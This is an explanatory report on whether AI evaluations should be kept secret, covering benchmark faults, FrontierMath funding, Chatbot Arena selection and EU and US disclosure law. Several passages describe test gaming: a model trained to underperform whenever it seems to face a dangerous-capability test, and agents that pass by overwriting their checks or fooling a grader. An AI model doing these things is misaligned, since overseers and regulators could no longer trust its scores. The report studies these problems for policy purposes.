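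The team simulated this using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an online lender. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, the hidden rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate than the public one. The gap was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. With little information, about half of the qualified applicants missed out on a loan they would have received under the public rule. People with few connections did worst because they had the least information.

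Ghalme and colleagues call the accuracy lost by hiding the rule the "price of opacity". It can be negative, because applicants' bad guesses about the rule sometimes correct the bank's mistakes. But hiding the rule always reduces accuracy if it changes the outcome for more than twice the share of applicants that the public rule gets wrong. Suppose the public rule gets 5% of applicants wrong, and hiding it changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5% can be corrections, so at least 7% are new mistakes, and the bank's error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

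Past decisions can mislead people too. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a judge who changes the rule over time and people who respond to an average of the old rules, as students do when they rely on past admission cutoffs. In some settings, hiding the current rule multiplies the judge's worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* measures how long people remember old rules. If each older rule counts 10% less than the one after it, *γ* is 0.9 and the factor is about ten. An ordinary judge might do much better than this worst case.

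These results support publishing a test's design more than publishing its items. The bank's rule corresponds to the design, which covers what the test measures and what counts as a pass. A developer that doesn't know what a tester considers an adequate safeguard may spend months building the wrong one.

### A tester who knows less than the developer

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of theory to AI. In its model, society cares about a large set of tasks, but the tester knows only some of them and the developer may know others. If the tester publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the tester draws a task at random from a private list, the developer prepares for everything it thinks might be on the list. That can include tasks the tester has never thought of, as long as the developer doesn't know the tester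 has missed them.

The benefit of hiding the questions depends on what the developer expects the test to contain. Suppose the public cares equally about cyber and biological risks, but the developer expects 60% of the tasks to be about cyber. The mismatch is then 0.1. The paper proves that the loss to society is at most four times the mismatch, which here is 40% of the largest possible loss. Once the mismatch reaches 0.25, this bound no longer limits the loss. A developer that expects a private test to resemble the familiar public ones may prepare no more broadly than before.

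Repeated testing weakens the incentive further, because the developer learns what the tester tends to ask. The tester can slow this learning by using fewer tasks each time, but then the score depends more on luck. With 400 tasks in total and 8 in each round, the paper's guarantee runs out by the 17th round. With one task per round, it lasts until the 134th, but the variance of the score is about eight times as high.

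The tester can correct this by continually finding gaps in its list, for example from reports of failures in real use, and filling them. The team simulated 200 rounds using data from 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The developer's priorities drifted steadily away from society's unless the tester made corrections, in which case they drifted at first and then came back. Revealing many tasks and updating rarely, as many public benchmarks do, gave the worst results. Real testers may struggle to update quickly enough. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds each year. The simulation also relies on assumptions about how developers respond, so it is not evidence of what real companies do.

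This model conflicts somewhat with the same researchers' proposal to publish test design, because the model depends on hiding which abilities the tester measures, and those are part of the design. A tester could publish a syllabus of 100 topics and hide which 10 it will use, as in the classroom example. That would encourage developers to cover the whole syllabus, but they would also know that they could ignore everything outside it.

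### Gaming or real improvement

The models reach different conclusions partly because they rest on opposite assumptions about preparation. Braverman and Garg assume that applicants' changes never make them better qualified, while Truong and colleagues assume that developers always improve at the tasks they prepare for and never game the test. A tester wants to discourage preparation that is pure gaming, but wants more of it when it brings real improvement, and then cares mainly about how widely that improvement spreads.

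A judge may be able to influence whether people improve or game the test. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2019 that a well-chosen scoring rule can lead people to put their effort into real improvement, according to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026). But gaming usually takes less effort than honest work, and *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites earlier findings that a judge then can't encourage improvement without outside help, such as subsidies. Hiding the test items could also help by making gaming harder without changing how hard honest work is, because a developer can't train on questions it doesn't have.

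A developer can prepare for a safety test by gaming it or by making its model safer. Suppose a developer learns that a test includes requests for help with breaking into hospital computers. If it trains the model to refuse those particular requests, a criminal can reword them, and the developer has mostly gamed the test. If it builds a monitor that catches attempts to break into any computer, the model is safer. Both would raise the score, so the tester can't tell from the score alone which one the developer chose. The tester might be able to tell from a second set of requests that covers other targets and that the developer has not seen.

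### When the developer wants a low score

In all of these models, the test-taker wants a high score. This assumption fits tests of safeguards, such as whether an AI system refuses harmful requests, but not tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the 1,000 cyber tasks.

In that example, a developer with the test tasks could make a superficial fix, bringing the score down from 430 to the threshold of 400 by training the model to fail 30 of the tasks it had completed. Without the tasks, the developer would have to reduce the model's success rate on this whole class of attacks from 43% to 40%, which is much harder. Luck in the choice of tasks would typically move the score by about 15 in either direction, so a cautious developer might aim for 37% to leave a margin of safety.

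Lazear's argument for announcing the topics is also weaker for these tests. Suppose a model can carry out 100 kinds of attack and the developer can remove each ability at a cost of 0.5. As in the classroom, the developer would remove 10 abilities if told that the test covered those 10, and none if the test were secret. A student who learns 10 topics is better off than one who learns nothing, but removing 10 kinds of attack may protect hardly anyone if criminals can use the other 90. The secret test would at least measure the danger accurately, so the developer could add safeguards or delay the release.

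Even when the questions are secret, a developer could train a model to perform badly whenever it seems to be taking a test of dangerous capabilities. The developer would need to know only what such tests generally look like, not which questions the tester will ask.

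## What secret tests conceal: faulty items and conflicts of interest

Keeping a test secret shuts out developers who might game it, but also anyone else who might find a mistake in it. Researchers who want testers to publish their tests argue that outsiders find errors the test makers miss, and that secrecy hides who has had access to the questions.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI published it in January 2025. Experts submitted the questions, and the organizers kept those that leading models got wrong. This made the exam hard but also let mistakes through, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that human reviewers did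 not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Later in 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, used AI and human reviewers to check the chemistry and biology answers against published research. It found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

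The organizers' own estimates are lower. In audits of 300 questions, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time overall and 18% of the time in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one expert's dissent is enough to count as an error, so part of the gap between the organizers' estimates and FutureHouse's comes from how each defines an error. Even at 15.4%, about 385 answers in the whole exam would be doubtful.

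In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, and the team ran several leading models on each question eight times to see whether any reached the official answer. In-house experts made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689.

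One of the repaired questions concerns a way to speed up a language model by having a small model draft each word and a larger one accept or reject it. The question asked how often the larger model would accept a draft if the same model played both roles. In theory, the larger model accepts a word with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the large and small models give that word. If the models are the same, *p* equals *q*, so the answer is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because chips can make slightly different rounding errors in the two roles. The question's author might still defend that answer as true of real machines, so it can be hard to say whether an item is wrong.

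The 1,143 repairs include items where only the worked explanation was faulty, which does not affect scores. Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the team changed the question or the answer, and by about 8 to 12 points across all text-only items. These figures imply that the team changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. Some of the improvement may come from the method, since the team used models' answers to decide which official answers to doubt. Alibaba also had its own model in the comparison, although it gained no more than most of the other models.

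The repairs hardly changed the ranking of the seven models. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both versions of the exam, Claude Opus 4.6 second and GPT-5.2 third. The faulty version was therefore adequate for a reader who only wanted to know which model was best.

Faulty items matter more when a tester compares a score with a safety threshold. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cyber tasks are impossible because of mistakes in their set-up. A model that completes 390 tasks stays below the threshold of 400, or 40%, even though it has completed 43% of the 900 tasks that work. The tester would therefore report a dangerous model as acceptable.

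Humanity's Last Exam also kept a private set of questions to check whether models had trained on the public ones. If the private questions went through the same quick review, they probably contain similar mistakes, but FutureHouse and Alibaba could not check them.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways because they have an environment and more complicated scoring rules. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 agent tests that leading AI companies use or that have won awards at academic conferences. They drew up a checklist and applied it to ten of the tests, all open-source. When the checklist pointed to a fault, they ran experiments to measure how much the fault changed the scores.

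In seven of the ten tests, an agent could complete a task without the ability being tested, or fail for an unrelated reason. Seven had scoring rules that could count a failure as a success or the reverse. All ten had gaps in how their results were reported, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Fault | Effect |
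|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline section | Handle customers' requests under an airline's rules | Some requests are impossible by design, and an agent passes those by changing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | The agent can overwrite the checks on its own work | An agent can score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The checks vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | Scores are about 31 points too high |
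| OSWorld, Chrome section | Use a web browser | Websites have changed since the test came out, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

The agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model of the previous year. Faults like these can also change rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found weak checks had misranked 24% of the top 50 entries on SWE-bench Verified.

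The team chose popular tests whose code it could read, so "seven out of ten" is not an estimate for all agent tests. Secret tests might be better, because their makers can spend more on them, or worse, because fewer people look for faults.

### Whether private reviewers could have found the same faults

Private reviewers could have found most of these faults, given enough access and time. Zhu and colleagues worked by reading code and running agents, which an auditor under a duty of confidentiality could also do. They also tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a test that some of them had built, and found a serious fault once they knew what to look for. Its grader detected one kind of database attack by looking for a "sleep" command in the database's log, but did not check that the command had run. An agent could therefore pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, which raised scores by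 32.5 points.

A reviewer who saw only the questions would have missed that fault and the ones in SWE-Lancer and KernelBench, because these faults are in the environment or the scoring code. The broken tasks in OSWorld worked when the test came out, so only a reviewer who checked again later would have found them.

The most informative example of private review is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, some of which would take a specialist several days to solve. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12,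 which left 338.

Private reviewers found the faults, but they took 18 months, while FutureHouse published its audit of Humanity's Last Exam within a year of the exam's release. The comparison is a little unfair to Epoch, because AI became much better at research mathematics in those 18 months and an earlier review might have missed many of the errors. Epoch also announced the errors itself. A less candid tester could have quietly corrected the faulty problems or left them alone, and a company that had failed the test could not have challenged them.

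The main advantage of publishing a test is that its makers don't have to choose the reviewers. FutureHouse already had software for searching the scientific literature and could publish its findings without asking the exam's organizers. An auditor can supply the same expertise, but someone has to pay for the audit, and the tester may choose the auditor and decide how much of the audit to make public.

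### Who had the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is also the best-documented case of a tester hiding who had access to a test. The mathematicians who wrote its problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or use online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author believed that most of the mathematicians expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private, with only Epoch running the test.

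OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to all of them and to the solutions for all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not study the problems as OpenAI could.

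Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and asked for it before announcing the test in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model and reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions. The LessWrong post drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Epoch confirmed OpenAI's access in a reply and later published the full terms.

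Epoch's accounts of what its contract allowed it to disclose differ. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract barred it from disclosing where the money came from or that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch AI later stated that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both could be true if Epoch was allowed to mention a sponsor but not to name it. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI company, without naming the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he conceded Epoch "should have pushed harder" to be open with contributors.

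The accounts of the held-out set differ too. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had not seen it and that it allowed Epoch to verify results independently. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified o3's score. Epoch then said that it was "finalizing" the set and that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. OpenAI could still have paid mathematicians to solve the problems, or trained a model on similar ones.

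Apart from the held-out set, the main safeguard was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Several commenters on the post pointed out that OpenAI could still run the test on many versions of a model and keep whichever did best, without training on the questions. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath "strongly held out", but a company that has most of the solutions can compare versions this way as often as it likes.

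None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's own tests of OpenAI's models produced different results from OpenAI's, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used better tools or more computation, or tested the models on different problems. Its results may have come from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch's came from 290.

Later results are evidence against cheating. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and that Epoch withheld the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the withheld ones. It solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, one would expect the opposite. Eight problems are too few to rule out a small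 advantage, but this comparison was possible only because Epoch withheld some of the problems.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. If the 98% covers all 43 problems that remained after the corrections, the model failed at most one. It must then have solved nearly all the held-out problems too, so access to the solutions cannot explain the score.

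Epoch has since introduced a test that needs no answer key. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No sponsor can hold the solutions in advance, and there is no key to contain wrong answers, although someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. This works for mathematics, but a computer cannot check in the same way whether a model's advice would help somebody make a pathogen.

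In November 2024, Epoch could have published everything its critics wanted to know without revealing a single problem. They asked who had paid for the test, who owned the problems, who had the solutions, and what the owner had promised not to do with them. A tester could publish a long and careful account of a test's design and still leave these facts out.

### Unequal access and paying customers

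A company can also benefit from special access without seeing any questions in advance. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the organizers rank models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4.

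The best of many scores is partly luck, as with the 400 random lists. Suppose the 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each score by 10 points in either direction. The best one will then score about 20 points above its true level, and a reader who sees only that score won't know about the other 26. A difference of 20 points can move a model up several places.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In their experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's success rate on an automatic test that resembles the Arena. The test does not use human votes, so the gain on the Arena itself could be smaller.

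The organizers disputed the findings, saying that every company was welcome to submit more models and that a company that chose to run fewer tests had not been treated unfairly. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favoritism, although small developers may not have 27 versions to submit. But the statistical problem would remain even if every company tested 27 versions. The organizers could address it by publishing the number of private versions behind each score, or by ranking the chosen version only on votes cast after its release.

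Some testers also have a financial interest in the companies they test. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) warn about companies that both sell training data to AI developers and run private tests of their models. Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards, is one such company. Truong and colleagues, citing them, add that a tester selling access or advice might subtly shape a test to favor paying clients.

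If the same experts write training examples for a client and questions for a private test, the client could gain an advantage without anybody intending it. Both sets of material will reflect the experts' favorite topics and their idea of a good answer, so the client's model will have practiced for the test without seeing any of it. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a test raised scores on the unseen half, which suggests that such practice could raise the client's score. But the warning is about incentives, and it is not evidence that any company has favored a client. A tester could address much of the concern by naming its clients and stating whether the same people write the training data and the test.

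### Declaring what a test assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a form of disclosure that leaves the test items secret. Regulators would require AI developers to list the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify each one. Developers would publish the list unless it could alert criminals to new threats, and independent experts would assess it. If the justifications were inadequate, regulators could stop the developer from continuing.

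For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, harmful ones.
- The testers have drawn out the full extent of the model's abilities.

Tests meant to give early warning about future models need more assumptions, such as that milder abilities will appear long enough before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions for misuse by criminals. They currently see no way to justify several of them for AI systems that act on their own, which might cause harm in ways no human tester has thought of. Applied strictly, the proposal could therefore halt much AI development, and some opponents will object to that more than to the disclosure.

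In the cyber example, the developer would have to explain why a model that completes fewer than 400 of the 1,000 tasks could not carry out a serious attack. Without seeing the tasks, an expert could object that real attackers would let the model try each one many more times than the tester did. A declaration might also have exposed the fault in τ-bench if it had included the scoring rule. Under that rule, an agent passes an impossible request by leaving the booking unchanged, so a reader could work out that an agent that does nothing would pass.

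The list does not cover who paid for a test, who has seen it, or how many versions a company tested before publishing a score, but a regulator could easily add these. Under those requirements, Epoch would have had to reveal OpenAI's access in November 2024 or make a false statement.

Even a longer list of disclosures would not reveal wrong answer keys. Epoch could have truthfully declared that expert mathematicians had vetted all its problems, and about 40% of them would still have needed correction or removal. Someone had to work through the problems to find that out.

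## What the law makes developers disclose, and to whom

Hardly any AI law gives outsiders the right to obtain a test's problems. None of the main laws on advanced AI requires developers to publish their test sets, though people who argue about secret tests often assume that regulators want this. In the European Union, developers have to describe their tests to a regulator and, if they follow the official code of practice, show it a few samples. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, large developers have to publish summaries.

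One European provision does give authorities the test data itself, but it covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, not general models like the one in the cyber example. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

| Rule | What the developer must show | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Description of the tests, with results | AI Office, on request | Items and answer keys, which the list does not mention | In force |
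| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Testing data sets for high-risk systems | Regulators | Source code, unless other checks fall short | Main duties on these systems start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model itself, for the regulator to test | AI Office and its experts | Nothing that the evaluation needs | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions, results and at least five samples per test | AI Office | Only what national security law protects | In use, but voluntary |
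| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for the products that companies build on them. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them for serious risks and keep technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, with the results, criteria, metrics and method for finding the model's limitations.

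Most of the items on the list concern test design. For the 1,000-item test, the developer would have to explain how it tested the model's hacking ability and scored the attempts, and report that the model completed 430 tasks. The list does not include the tasks themselves, the answer keys or the transcripts.

The developer gives this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, when the office asks for it. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. For models released before the rules began, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

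Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, full access to the data sets used to train, validate and test a "high-risk" AI system, as far as they need it for their work. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. An authority can also demand source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and its other checks have proved insufficient. The 1,000-item test would probably fall outside Article 74, because it tests a general model rather than a high-risk system.

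The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Annex XI and Articles 74, 78 and 92 as they were, but changed who can use the powers in Article 74. The AI Office now supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these, it can use Article 74's powers over data sets and source code. It can also inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to preserve data.

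The same amendments postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, an authority that obtained a company's testing data would have few requirements to check it against.

Article 78 requires regulators and their experts to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the risk of leaks, but could prevent an authority from rechecking a test if somebody finds a fault years later.

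Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can run its own tests on a general-purpose model, and the developer must give it access. The Office can do this if the developer's documents don't settle whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and to anything else the developer's employees can reach. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. AISI, by contrast, has to ask companies for a similar guarantee.

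The regulation also addresses conflicts of interest. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These would include a tester's contracts to sell training data to those companies, the conflict that Bansal and Maini warn about.

The Commission must give a developer facing a fine the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see unredacted documents on the file but may not share the contents with the developer. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them, and the right of access does not cover its internal documents. The regulation does not mention test items, so it is unclear whether these outside advisers could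 read the questions in a secret test that the developer had failed.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. It had said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University.

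Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, ask developers to send the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include the following about its tests:

- All results that help explain the model's systemic risks.
- A description of the tests and tasks, and of how the developer ran and scored them.
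- The methods the developer used to draw out the model's full abilities.
- Comparisons with human scores, where they exist, and between versions of the model.
- At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

A sample can be a single answer or the full record of an agent's attempt. Developers must also include any record that is important for understanding a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. It can also ask for a more detailed description of the evaluations, which developers must keep for at least ten years after release.

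The developer must send the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. It cannot redact trade secrets, but the AI Office must protect them under Article 78. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version first. The AI Office may therefore not see the samples until the public is already using the model, too late to use them to find a faulty test before release.

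The chapter doesn't require developers to hand over complete test sets, but their evaluations must be reproducible, meaning that others could obtain consistent results with the same data and methods. One way to show this is to securely release "adequate amounts" of test data and code to the AI Office. Another is to have independent testers reproduce the results, so a developer can meet the requirement without giving the office its test data.

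### Tests run by outsiders

Developers that follow the Code must normally have independent external evaluators test their models too. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluators.

The evaluators can send the AI Office a description of the access and resources the developer gave them, but nothing else directly. This description could still be useful, for example if an evaluator had only three days with the model, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer includes the evaluators' findings in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators decide whether to publish them.

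The Code also protects external tests from the developer. During the evaluations the Code requires before release, the developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. After release, the developer may store and analyze outside testers' results to assess and reduce systemic risks, but may not train its models on the inputs or outputs without permission. This seems to leave room for some gaming, because a developer could adjust a separate filter to block the test questions without training the model on them.

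These protections make it harder to supply the five samples. If an evaluator keeps its questions from the developer, the developer can't include samples of them in its report. The evaluator could provide them in its own report, but the Code does not require this. The AI Office could therefore receive less supporting data for a held-out test run by an outsider than for a test the developer ran itself.

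The public may see very little. Developers have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish one for a model that is similar to, or safer than, an existing one. CSET argues that this significantly reduces public scrutiny of developers' safety practices. Some developers publish more than they have to, as OpenAI did with its system card for Astra.

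### What five samples can reveal

Five samples are enough to show the AI Office what a test looks like, but too few to show that it is sound. If a share *f* of the items in a large test is faulty, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one faulty item is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 100 of the 1,000 cyber tasks are impossible, *f* is 0.1, and the chance with five samples is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The AI Office would need 29 samples to raise that to 95%.

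| Share of items that are faulty | Chance that five samples include a fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 40% | 92% | 6 |

Five samples would therefore probably have been enough to raise doubts about FrontierMath, where about 40% of the problems needed correction or removal. If 15.4% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong, however, five samples would have included no wrong answers 43% of the time.

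These figures also assume the reader recognizes every fault she sees, which FrontierMath's original reviewers did not. If she notices only half of the faulty items she sees, her chance of catching a fault in a test with 10% faulty items falls from 41% to 23%, the same as if only 5% were faulty and she noticed them all.

Some faults might not show up in the samples because the Code calls for inputs and outputs, but not answer keys or grading software. A reviewer might see an agent's full attempt and still not know that the grader passes any agent that types the word "sleep", as CVE-Bench's grader did. She might suspect it if the sample included the score and an obviously failed attempt had passed.

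The developer also draws the samples itself. The Code requires them to be random, but the AI Office cannot tell from five samples whether they are. A developer could draw 50 and send the five that look best. The office could make this harder by choosing the item numbers when it asks for more samples.

Five samples per test are more useful as a check on a developer's testing as a whole. If a Model Report covers ten tests and 10% of the items in each are faulty, there is a 99.5% chance that the 50 samples include at least one faulty item. The AI Office could then ask for more samples from the test where it found the fault. About 140 would be enough to estimate a 10% fault rate to within roughly 5 percentage points.

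Larger samples would not endanger most tests. Even 29 items are less than 3% of the 1,000-item test, and they would go to a regulator that has no model to train. The objection to larger samples is stronger when each transcript contains instructions for an attack, or when the test is small. FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, has 48 original problems, so 29 samples could expose more than half of them.

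### Summaries in California and New York

The United States has no federal statute on the subject, and the main laws come from two states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

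California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of those risks, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card.

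In the cyber example, the developer could probably comply by publishing a few paragraphs that explain the threshold of 400, report the score of 430 and describe the new safeguards. It would not have to publish any tasks or transcripts, or send them to the state. It would have to state how far outsiders were involved in the testing, but not who owned the questions or who had seen the answers, the facts that critics of FrontierMath wanted.

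Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law does not require the state to collect it routinely, so an unjustified redaction could easily go unnoticed.

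SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that reported a reassuring score while knowing that 100 of the tasks were impossible might break this rule. A developer that had never checked the tasks might be able to rely on the exception, so the rule does more to deter lying about a test than to encourage developers to check it for mistakes.

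Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed such assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

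New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have made large developers record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They would have had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

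For the cyber test, that would probably have meant keeping the tasks, the simulated computers, the grading software, and a note of the tools and computing limits. The bill required developers to record and keep this material, but not to publish it. Its reference to third parties set how detailed the records had to be, but gave no outsider a right to read them. The bill gave the state's attorney general access to a developer's safety protocol on request, but had no similar provision for the test records.

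The amended law dropped this duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one modeled on California's law.

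The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires the same published summaries as SB 53 and allows the same redactions. It has no provision on recording tests so that others can repeat them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York could still require more disclosure later. The amended law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to restore something like the replication duty. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" with the office, but it covers their addresses, main owners and contact people, not their tests.

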